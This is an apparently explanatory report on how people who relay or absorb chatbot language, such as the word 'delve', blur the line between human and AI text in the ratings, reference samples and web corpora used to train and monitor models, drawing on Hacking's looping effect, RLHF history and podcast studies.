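# People who behave as if instructed by AI, and what this does to oversight data

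## What does it mean to behave as if instructed by AI, and which data are at stake?

People who use AI systems sometimes act as though the system had told them what to say or do. They post a chatbot's answer under their own name, follow a plan it produced, pick up words it uses often, or imitate it for fun. Some of them also supply oversight data, the records of human writing, behaviour or judgement that companies and researchers use to train, test or monitor AI systems. These records are treated as human, which is at least partly wrong when a model shaped them, and a later model may learn from the mislabelled records.

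A contractor who helped to train ChatGPT lost the job for using AI to do the work. OpenAI relies on outside workers to improve its models, and Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read real users' conversations for this purpose. Hundreds of contractors on that project rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses, and check, among other things, that they are not too flattering. The following week, Cox (2026) described the contractor's dismissal in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The termination letter cited the "authenticity" of the work. "I just needed a little boost and turned to AI," the contractor said. Another worker told Cox that people do this all the time. These anonymous accounts come from a handful of people, on projects that can include more than ten thousand, so they show that the practice exists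 but not how common it is.

Until the employer stepped in, whatever this contractor submitted counted as a person's opinion of a machine's answer, and it may have been one. The submitted form would look much the same whether a rater read the answer, reached a verdict, and used a chatbot only to phrase the comment, or let the chatbot reach the verdict too.

### Five behaviours

In this report, prose provenance means who chose the words of a text, and idea provenance means who decided what it says. The words and ideas have different sources in several of the behaviours that people group together as "acting like an AI".

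| Behaviour | Example | Who chose the words | Who chose the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following written instructions to act as an assistant | A contractor writes a sample answer under a company's guidelines | The person, within the guidelines | The person, within limits that the company set |
| Absorbing AI-like style | A podcast host starts to say "delve" after months of chatbot use | The person, from a vocabulary that a model has shifted | The person |
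| Playing an AI persona on purpose | Someone answers strangers' questions in a chatbot's manner | The person, in imitation of a model | The person |
| Carrying out a model's plan in one's own words | A manager asks a chatbot how to run a negotiation, then writes every email unaided | The person | Largely the model |
| Relaying | A student posts a chatbot's answer as their own, unchanged and unchecked | The model | The model |

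Written-instruction work needs no model. A person writes as an AI assistant, following a company's description of how it should answer, so that a model can later imitate the result. Someone who plays an AI persona, the character of an AI assistant or agent, instead copies a machine that already exists. Relaying, the plainest of the five cases, is called "meat proxy" in 2026 slang. It includes the echoborg, psychologists' term for a person who speaks a chatbot's lines aloud.

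Real texts often don't fit a single row. In the experiment behind *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a language model's drafts towards their own style. The edited versions had five times as many contractions as the drafts, but the editors removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes, which many readers now associate with AI. The wording of such a text comes from both the person and the model, and nobody can tell from the text who supplied the ideas.

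This affects any attempt to tell human from machine text by the wording alone. A detector, a system that estimates whether a person or a model wrote something, has only the words as input, so it can wrongly flag someone who thought out every sentence but has absorbed AI-like style, and it can miss someone who wrote up a model's plan in plain English. OpenAI's contractors have no better method. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern. The signs they look for include repetitive words, overuse of the em dash and suspiciously fast work, and only the last of these doesn't depend on the wording.

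### Three kinds of data

The largest body of data at stake is the web corpus. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. Few of the writers meant to teach a model anything, and the collection includes both forum answers that people worked out alone and answers that they relayed from a chatbot. The effect on pretraining depends mostly on how much of the text has changed and whether the change is large enough for a model to learn.

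Human reference samples are far smaller and serve a different purpose. Detector developers need them to measure the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI. Researchers who study AI-like style need them too, because the term means wording and structure measurably more common in model output than in human text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For example, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had several OpenAI models polish or rephrase older texts, including company emails from 2000 and 2001 and school essays from 2012. They then scored each word by comparing how often it occurred before and after. Words that the models kept adding, above all "delve", scored high.

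The dates make those emails and essays verified human text, meaning text whose authorship rests on a date, supervision or some other check that does not involve a detector. Using a detector to verify the text would make tests of that detector circular. If a researcher collects essays written in 2026 and discards those that a detector flags, the sample loses the people who have come to write like a chatbot, and the detector's false positive rate looks lower than it is. Old texts avoid this problem, but they only show how people wrote before they had chatbots to talk to.

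Demonstration and preference data come from people whom developers pay or ask to help shape a model's behaviour. Demonstration data are example answers for a model to imitate. Preference data record which of two or more answers a rater preferred. No company could have a person judge every answer a model gives in training, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, on the ratings they have. It learns to give high scores to the kinds of answer that raters preferred. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rater's choice therefore affects many answers that the rater never saw.

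Ratings had faults before raters began asking chatbots for help. A worker with experience at several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices add noise, which tends to cancel out over many raters. But if a hundred raters consult the same model, their ratings share its biases, and adding more such raters does not remove them.

### Hacking's looping effect

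The philosopher Ian Hacking spent much of his career on what happens to people when experts classify them. In his 2006 London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, he writes that people are "moving targets because our investigations interact with them, and change them". He argues that kinds of people, such as the obese or the genius, are therefore not the fixed classes we tend to imagine, with properties that research will uncover. Once the people in a class have changed, what experts knew about them no longer quite fits, and the classification has to change too. Hacking called this the looping effect.

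Multiple personality was one of Hacking's main examples. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it after some sensational cases. Unhappy people came forward with the symptoms their doctors expected, at first with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to expect more personalities, and therapists tried to draw out more as part of treatment. They also settled on childhood sexual abuse as the cause. Television talk shows made this common knowledge, and patients then recovered memories of abuse. In the 1980s Hacking had written that there could never be bars for people with multiple personality ("splits") as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one.

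A name does not achieve this by itself. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) describes five elements that act on one another: the classification, the people in it, the institutions that deal with them, the experts, and the knowledge those experts produce, whether or not it is true. The label "sounds like AI" now has most of these elements, most visibly on English Wikipedia. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) gathered 11,882 cases from October 2024 to September 2026 in which editors tagged a page as containing AI-generated text. In 6,046 of them, the editor gave a reason. Editors identify features of suspect pages and add them to a guide, "Signs of AI writing", and other editors take the wording of their complaints from it.

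The guide also narrows what editors say. The number of distinct words in a body of text grows roughly as its length raised to some power. Morgenstern and colleagues put that power at 0.44 for reasons that cite the guide and 0.60 for those that do not, so doubling the amount of text adds about 36% more distinct words when the guide is cited and 52% when it is not. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, while more and more editors gave only a link to the guide or to a noticeboard. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the totals reflect the habits of a few people. The shift towards bare links still appears when those three are excluded, but it comes later.

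Writers also respond to the label. A tool called Humanizer turns Wikipedia's guide into a list of patterns for an AI agent to remove from a text. By November 2026 it had more than 63,400 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, though stars measure interest rather than use. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) provides better evidence, based on word counts in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million scientific papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and a few similar words started to become less common in April 2024, just after other researchers had publicly identified such words as typical of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept becoming more common.

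Geng and Trotta argue that the drop in abstracts came too early to be explained by OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The decline in speech is harder to interpret. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in podcasts around the middle of 2024 and then declined, when the word had become notorious and people were also moving to models that used it less. Even in the abstracts, the drop may not mean that researchers used ChatGPT less. They may have kept using it and deleted the telltale words, in which case labeling those words as signs of AI only made the text look more human. Cox quotes a document for OpenAI's contractors that includes the rule "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," since people hide AI use more easily once they know the signs.

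Hacking's idea fits less well in other respects. He wrote about ways to be a person, and few people live as "someone who sounds like AI". The label describes a text and only then casts doubt on its author. People also disagree about what the label covers. High school and college students in Vermont told Morgenstern and colleagues that AI writing is neutral and has no opinions, whereas Wikipedia's editors complained that it is promotional and too enthusiastic. A student and an editor who both wanted to avoid suspicion would therefore have to change their prose in opposite ways.

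The largest difference concerns awareness. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking allowed that a label can affect people who don't know it. Refugees who speak no English still take on the characteristics of "women refugees" because officials and aid workers treat them as such. Schools once put hyperactive children in bare, quiet classrooms, which affected them whether or not they had ever heard the word "hyperactive". In both cases, though, somebody had applied the classification, whereas much imitation of AI needs no classification by anyone. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". They tended to keep using its word when they later described new pictures without the chatbot. Only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

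People's beliefs about their partner can still affect how they behave. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people matched their vocabulary to a machine's more closely when they thought they were talking to a computer. But that belief is about the machine, not about what kind of person they are. Hacking's comparison with microbes suits such cases. Microbes evolve resistance to our drugs, which in turn affects us, but they are unaware of it. Hacking distinguished this kind of feedback from looping.

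The distinction matters because people who respond to the label move away from AI-like style, or hide it, while people who imitate without noticing move towards it. Both can happen in the same population, and even in the same writer with different words, so counting one famous word will not show which effect is stronger.

### A loop in the data and a loop in people

AI developers already know about model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output. This feedback loop involves no change in people, and real data from people help to prevent it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses a setting in which a relatively small amount of such data steadies repeated training even when synthetic text is abundant. It is therefore important that data labelled as human really come from people.

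Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe model collapse as a loop in the data and identify another loop one step earlier, in people. A model shapes what someone decides or says before anyone records the result as human. The usual remedies are to keep data from before AI, filter out synthetic text and commission new work from people. They argue that these can keep a corpus clean but cannot make the behaviour behind it independent of the models again. In an opinion essay, *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, Schneier and Palmer (2026) voice a similar fear that models will imitate their own patterns and people will learn to imitate them too.

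The argument is strong against filtering out model-written text and against commissioning new text from people. Even a perfect filter would leave text by people whom models have influenced, and a writer hired today may have used a chatbot that morning. The argument is weaker against old data. An email from 2001 is free of ChatGPT's influence, though it isn't evidence of what people think or how they write now. Influence also varies in degree. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training, but their evidence is about individual words. Someone who has adopted a chatbot's word for a cup can still have knowledge that the chatbot lacks.

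It is unknown how many people let AI influence more than their vocabulary. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases where a person takes an AI's recommendation or framing into a decision that matters, with little checking or thought of their own. Asking a chatbot for background information does not count. They offer an argument and no new measurements, and they say there is not enough evidence to show how widespread delegation is. Most of the studies they cite asked people about their intentions or habits instead of observing what they did. Older research on automation also gives reasons for caution, since people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes reject them after seeing a single error.

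For the loop to damage oversight data, four things have to happen in order: people change what they write, do or judge because of AI; the change enters the data that developers and researchers use; it goes unnoticed there, so the records still pass as ordinary human data; and it alters what developers train. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A podcast host can say "delve" every week, for example, without changing how any model behaves. In the case of the dismissed contractor, the third step failed because the employer noticed. Cox's reporting doesn't show how many other cases the employer missed.

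## Was the AI assistant's manner first written by people?

Developers had people write the AI assistant's replies before there was a chatbot for anyone to imitate. Its manner therefore came partly from people, whereas the first of those steps assumes that the AI came first and people changed afterwards.

Two researchers at Anthropic, which later made Claude, invented 14 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes this as ad hoc work done before any of the paper's tests. A pretrained language model continues the text it is given, so after 14 conversations with a courteous assistant, the most likely next answer is also courteous. The assistant never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation in these conversations, yet the models often avoided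 harmful behaviour. The researchers had written only part of the assistant's character, and the models presumably supplied the rest from what they had learned about such characters in pretraining.

The researchers then trained the character into the model so it no longer needed the script. They ran their largest model, with the script in place, over a mixture of ordinary text and questions from Stack Exchange. At each point they recorded the 50 most likely next tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and their probabilities. They then trained models to reproduce those probabilities without the script. If C is the script, a model that had assigned a text X the probability P(X) learned to assign it P(X|C).

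OpenAI used more writers to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote example answers for about 13,000 training prompts, most of which they had also written. They also ranked sets of four to nine model answers to some 33,000 prompts. The example answers averaged 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Answers that short are unlikely to have taught a model the long, sectioned answers now typical of chatbots, but they could teach it the role of an assistant. Customers were already writing that role into their prompts. An illustrative prompt that Ouyang and colleagues print introduces an AI assistant as "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly" and includes the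 assistant's opening offer of help.

OpenAI chose its contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices. They also scored each applicant's answers to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of six out of seven. The chosen contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not explain the consensus. Shared instructions might explain it, or some answers may have been better than others.

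Anthropic selected its crowdworkers differently. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) assessed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

Two open projects followed in 2023. Databricks, a data software company, had trained a model called Dolly on examples that a Stanford team generated with OpenAI's software. OpenAI's terms forbid using such data for a competing model, so Databricks held a contest in which its 5,000 employees wrote the answers instead (SiliconANGLE, 2023). "We're trying to show the model how to behave," the chief executive told Tech Brew (*Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). Databricks told staff not to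 use generative AI and collected more than 15,000 records in eight categories, seven of them from the InstructGPT paper. OpenAssistant was a larger project, written by volunteers. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) count over 13,500 contributors and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 69,614 of them in the assistant's role.

By then ChatGPT was famous, and anyone writing as an AI assistant already knew how one sounded. Only the earlier work at Anthropic and OpenAI is good evidence that people wrote in this manner before AI assistants did. Even those writers had older examples to draw on. For instance, OpenAI told raters in its guidelines to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a "customer assistant".

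### From a rule to a tone

Anthropic summed up what it wanted as "helpful, honest, and harmless", and OpenAI as "helpful, truthful and harmless". These words leave a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first while it was collecting training data, but for the final evaluations it put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. OpenAssistant published its full guidelines, so readers can trace how its rules shaped the prose.

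Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a cold remedy. A friend who works in a pharmacy might reply, "Yes, unless it already has ibuprofen in it. Check the box." An OpenAssistant volunteer who knew the same fact had to write a much longer reply. Because medicine was a high-risk topic, the volunteer had to mention the dangers, explain that a language model can be wrong, and tell the person not to act without a professional's opinion. The reply also had to be polite, friendly, and free of typos, with paragraph breaks if it was long.

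Other volunteers then ranked the replies, with instructions to penalise missing warnings and poor formatting, so the friend's answer would probably lose. The project merged the rankings by counting how many people preferred each answer in every pair and accepting the strongest preferences first. If two people rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C, which doesn't show that the third person preferred B to A. Volunteers also earned points when others ranked their replies highly, which gave them a reason to write what rankers liked.

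Across thousands of replies, one writer's jokes and another's bluntness appear only occasionally, while the warning appears whenever the topic is risky. A model trained on the replies learns the warning as a regular part of the role. In this way, a rule about conduct becomes a recognisable tone that nobody fully specified. Kilcher and colleagues found that the trained models' answers were highly consistent with the guidelines. A stricter test would be to train one model on answers written freely and another on answers to the same questions written under the guidelines.

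The same process can produce neutrality. When a prompt asked for an opinion, volunteers had to present at least two common viewpoints and attribute none of them to the assistant. OpenAI's contractors recorded whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. The students in Vermont who thought that AI writing has no opinions had noticed a trait that the volunteers wrote on purpose and the contractors checked for.

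### Where did "delve" come from?

The published guidelines don't tell anyone to write "delve", and OpenAI's guidelines asked for clear language. Yet in abstracts on PubMed, a biomedical database, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 word forms that ChatGPT overused and that had spiked without an obvious scientific reason, then looked for the cause.

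The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in abstracts that ChatGPT wrote. This counts against the mix of training text as the explanation, but does not rule it out, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 suggested that later training was the cause. Human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were about equally predictable to the base version, which had only been through pretraining. The rewrites were clearly more predictable to the chat version, which had also had fine-tuning and human feedback.

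Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, next compared individual words. They took the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had two versions of Llama 3.2 write the rest: a base version and one that had been through such training. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version. Of the 814 words it used significantly more often than the base version did, it used 813 more often than the people who wrote the real abstracts did.

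Some part of later training therefore changes the vocabulary. To test whether raters' taste was responsible, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They made 30 pairs, each matching an abstract that had many of the suspect words with one on the same subject that had few. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, 90% of them in Africa. Each participant saw 20 pairs and chose the abstract they preferred. After exclusions for inattention and haste, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the abstract with more of the suspect words.

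That preference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their regression allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it compares the share with zero when it should compare it with 50%. Their reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% one and a half standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

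The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing one of the 21 words after readers turned against them. In their earlier experiment, with 201 participants in India, people tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, and the results for the other words were inconclusive. Readers may also have turned against "nuanced" by 2025, since abstracts with many suspect words won only 46.6% of choices when "nuanced" was among them and 54.5% when it wasn't. Hacking would have recognised the problem: once people know a word as a sign of AI, new raters cannot show what raters thought of it in 2022. The original ratings could, but OpenAI has not published them.

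Even a small preference, if real, could matter because training can enlarge it. In InstructGPT's reward model, the gap between two answers' scores represents the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A split of 52.4% to 47.6% gives a gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. The main model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty with weight β keeps it close to the original model. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of producing the first answer instead of the second are multiplied by e^(gap/β). Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the factor e^4.8, or about 120. With β at 0.1, it would be only 2.6. Real training does not reach the optimum and real reward models are noisy, so this calculation does not estimate what happened to "delve", but it does show that a preference too slight for raters to notice in themselves could be enough to produce a large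 change.

A popular rival theory is that "delve" is ordinary in the English of the raters' home countries, especially Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no regional variety in the International Corpus of English in which the 21 words were especially common, but the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, too few to reliably estimate the frequency of a word that may occur once or twice per million. The little that OpenAI has published about its early raters doesn't support the theory either. Among the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, and the only African nationality was Zimbabwean. ChatGPT's later raters may have been different people.

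Raters' age could also matter. Nearly all these words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, and raters tend to be young, so the models may have sped up a change already under way. Alternatively, raters who skim an unfamiliar text may take a scholarly word as a sign of quality. In that case the preference comes from the rating task, and the same people might not show it when reading for themselves.

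### Instructions or values?

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers "follow the instructions or their innate values". If they follow instructions, they are performing a manner written mainly by the company, but if they follow their own values, the tastes of a few dozen people have spread to everyone who uses the model.

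The early projects don't show whether contractors were following written rules or expressing their own views. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another, but they worked under the same instructions. Juzek and Ward's participants were told only to choose what they preferred, so any preference they had was their own, but they were not doing the job for an AI company. A contractor whom OpenAI picked for agreeing with its researchers may also do neither, and instead try to guess what those researchers would choose.

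A randomised experiment could settle much of this. A company would divide its raters into three groups and show them all the same pairs of answers. One group's guidelines would reward caveats, another's would penalise them, and the third group would have no guidelines. If 75% of the first group and 30% of the second chose the more cautious answer, the instructions would explain most of the raters' choices. If all three groups chose it at about the same rate, the raters would be following their own taste. Some pairs should differ only in vocabulary, which the guidelines would not mention. The early guidelines cover warnings in detail but leave out most word choices, so raters had more room to follow their own taste in vocabulary.

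 To separate taste from haste, the company could also give some raters as long as they liked.

A clear answer would not settle whether a widespread taste for "nuanced" is a fault. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found that some AI-associated words have become more common in unscripted podcasts. They note that calling a model's taste for such words "misalignment" is ambiguous, because the model would match the preferences of the people who rated it but not those of many people who use it.

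### Two samples that were never independent

Part of what people call AI-like style began as a manner people adopted for a role, which models then amplified. The evidence is better for conduct, such as caveats and neutrality, than for vocabulary. "Human text" and "AI text" were not independent samples, because people wrote the pretraining text and the demonstrations and made the ratings. Some of them wrote like an assistant because a company or project had asked them to.

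OpenAssistant's filter for text pasted from ChatGPT could have caught messages that volunteers wrote themselves. The project's guidelines had volunteers warn people that the assistant, "as a language model", could make mistakes. The filter removed messages with phrases such as "as a large language model", so it would have removed a volunteer's warning if the volunteer had added the word "large".

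Samples can be dependent and still differ a great deal, and a detector needs only the difference. Amplification creates one. In large collections of text, the 813 words that Llama overused distinguish its abstracts from human ones, wherever the habit came from. The difference is harder to use on a single text. At 51.4 occurrences per million words, "nuanced" would appear in about one in 200 abstracts of 100 words, so a detector has to combine many weak signs. Those signs are least reliable for people whose work already requires an assistant's manner.

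### Who writes the examples now

Developers now get most of their example answers from models. According to Lambert, stronger models write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. InstructGPT's human demonstrations came to roughly 620,000 tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a model-written set of reasoning examples from 2025, has about 10 billion, some 16,000 times as many. A new model can therefore learn the assistant's manner from an older one without new human demonstrations, as the first Dolly did.

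People still write prompts, difficult tasks and the reference answers for tests. Specialists in mathematical reasoning and coding are in such demand that developers have to book them weeks ahead. Models have also replaced human ratings less than they have replaced human-written answers. A single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model can cost less than a cent. Academic studies find that model comparisons work about as well, but Lambert reports that the leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

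## Do people pick up AI language without meaning to?

Companies still pay people for their preferences, and those people have been reading chatbot prose for up to four years. If they have picked up its style, they bring some of it to the job even if they never open a chatbot at work. Written text is poor evidence of whether people have picked up the style. When "delve" becomes more common in scientific papers, researchers may have adopted the word, or they may have pasted in text from a model that overuses it. Unplanned conversation is better evidence because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into it.

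### "Delve" in conversation

For the July 2026 version of their study, Yakura and colleagues collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes, published between January 2017 and April 2026, and kept only unscripted talk. An episode needed at least two speakers who took turns, and it had to pass a classifier they had trained on human ratings of how spontaneous a recording sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions and filler words. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. The researchers transcribed all of it with the same software because they had noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably due to a change in YouTube's transcription model.

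Their score for ChatGPT's taste in words compares older human texts with the versions that OpenAI's models revised. If p is the share of texts that contain a word, the score is

score = ln(p_revised / (1 − p_revised)) − ln(p_original / (1 − p_original))

A word equally common before and after revision scores zero. "Delve" scored above 4, so revision multiplied its odds of appearing by more than e^4, or about 55. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models and prompts people used most, so the researchers took the median score over 1,000 random weightings of models, prompts and kinds of scientific abstract.

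To estimate what would have happened to "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a synthetic control. Economists use this method to judge the effect of a policy on one state by comparing it with a weighted mix of other states. Here the mix consists of words:

1. For each month, calculate the share of episodes that contain "delve".
2. Discard words that make bad comparisons. These are the 20 closest to "delve" in meaning, which speakers might swap for it, and the words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses.
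3. From the rest, pick the 100 words whose use changed most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
4. Give these words weights that add up to one, with none below zero, so that their weighted average follows "delve" as closely as possible before the release. Only a handful end up with any weight.
5. Extend the average past the release and compare it with the real "delve".

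In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The gap was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education figure narrowly missed statistical significance. It was 9% in a general sample, and in sports podcasts use of "delve" was 7% below its control.

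The researchers then repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as though ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. If the method often produced large gaps by chance, some of these words should have diverged from their controls as much as "delve" did, relative to how well each control had fitted before the release. None did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 comparison words.

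"Delve" is an extreme case. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls and 8 less common, but the change was statistically credible for only 15. After the release, the average word in this group grew about 7% a year faster than before, or about 11% over 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word in the group peaked about 50% above its control, but this figure takes each word at its highest point, which makes the effect look larger than it usually was.

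### A few minutes with a chatbot

Unlike the podcasts, the picture-guessing experiment with 496 people shows how a speaker came to use a word, because whether the chatbot said "mug" or "cup" was random. The researchers registered their plan in advance. After each of 12 rounds, the participants described the correct picture aloud. They used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if it had used the synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. When they finally had to choose the label they preferred, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time.

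Almost nobody had noticed the chatbot's choice of words, so few people can have copied it deliberately. It is less certain how far this amounts to a new habit. The test came minutes after the game, and participants described the new pictures for an imagined future player, so keeping to the game's vocabulary might have seemed helpful. The final choice between labels is a better measure of habit, and the effect there was smaller but still clear. All the words were also ordinary ones the participants already knew.

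People pick up each other's language in much the same way. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that users moved towards the model's style less than it moved towards theirs, at rates broadly similar to those between two people. But *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found a difference. When two people repeatedly described the same pictures to each other, they settled on ever shorter labels that both understood. Pairs of models did this too, but a person paired with a model did not, so borrowing a single word seems to be easier than building a shared shorthand.

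Chatbots have an unusually wide reach. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a few models, which nudge them all towards the same words, whereas the words people pick up from friends vary from friend to friend and from one social circle to another.

### Were the words rising anyway?

Anderson and colleagues looked for the same effect with a simpler method. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 from each of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, totaling 22 million words. The 20 AI-associated words they tracked became about 23% more common on average. Their synonyms became about 3% more common, which could be chance. "Boast" and "surpass" more than doubled, while "realm" and "crucial", which models also overuse, became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found. But it occurred only about 31 times before and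 about 50 times after, too few to rule out chance.

Equal numbers of episodes also contained different amounts of talk. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so part of the change may reflect who was speaking. "Align" became more common too, perhaps only because people now talk more about aligning AI.

Anderson and colleagues caution that ChatGPT may not be the cause. Many of these words were already becoming more common before its release, and they may have caught on without it, as "touch base" and "dude" once did. A synthetic control accounts for a steady rise, since the comparison words were rising at the same pace. It accounts less well for a word that was about to spread faster anyway, and new usages often spread slowly at first and then quickly.

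Yakura and colleagues tested for this by pretending that ChatGPT had come out earlier. They tried 28 false release dates, each followed by an 18-month window that ended before the real release. On average, use of the 36 words did not speed up after these dates. It sped up only when the window reached the actual release, and a permutation test of that timing gives p = 0.034. One word might have become more common then for unrelated reasons, but this is less plausible for a whole group of words whose only obvious connection is that ChatGPT overuses them. Random assignment rules out this objection in the experiment. ChatGPT may still have sped up a trend it did not start, which would also be an influence on how people talk.

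### Speech and print

The change in print is much larger. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Use of "delve" rose ninefold, from 0.07 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024. Quoting chatbots doesn't fully explain the increase, because the 2024 figure was 0.59 even in papers that did not mention language models in the abstract or introduction.

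The use of "delve" increased ninefold in print but only 44% in speech, which suggests that most of the written uses came from AI drafts and edits. Words that models avoid provide similar evidence. ChatGPT underuses "is" and "are", and Geng and Trotta found that both have become rarer in scientific abstracts. Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in podcasts for words that ChatGPT avoids, so people seem to pick up a chatbot's words more readily than they drop the ones it avoids. However, their study left out words as common as "is".

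AI drafting may not account for all the AI-style language in print. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) pointed out that someone may write an abstract in ChatGPT's style unaided because using a chatbot elsewhere has changed their writing habits. Counting words in finished texts can't distinguish this from AI drafting. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words overused by GPT-4.1 had become more common in news writing, while matched comparison words had not. This extends the pattern well beyond English and scientific writing, but journalists also draft with AI, so the same problem applies.

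| Evidence | Could a model have supplied the words directly? | Could the change have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts, Yakura and colleagues | Rarely: some scripted questions or adverts may remain | Unlikely for the group of words, possible for any one of them |
| Picture game, Yakura and colleagues | No | No |
| Podcasts, Anderson and colleagues | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes |
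| CHI papers, Kosch and colleagues | Yes | In part: the wider change in style began too early |
| Abstracts, Geng and Trotta | Yes | Unlikely, given the timing |
| News, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* | Yes | Less likely, since matched words did not rise |

To settle this question, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, record how much they use AI, and collect samples of their unaided speech or supervised writing. Anderson and colleagues call for roughly this kind of study. Kosch and colleagues did not follow individual authors, and CHI grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, so newcomers may account for some of the change.

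The writing in CHI papers has changed in more than a few fashionable words. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier on 157 function words, such as "of" and "while", which reveal little about a paper's subject. Given one paper from 2021 to 2023 and one from 2024 to 2026, it would correctly identify the later one about 86% of the time. For a similar split at 2014, the figure was 58%. The biggest change was a fall in "of", which fits a shift from phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" to "user interface adaptation". The papers also became harder to read.

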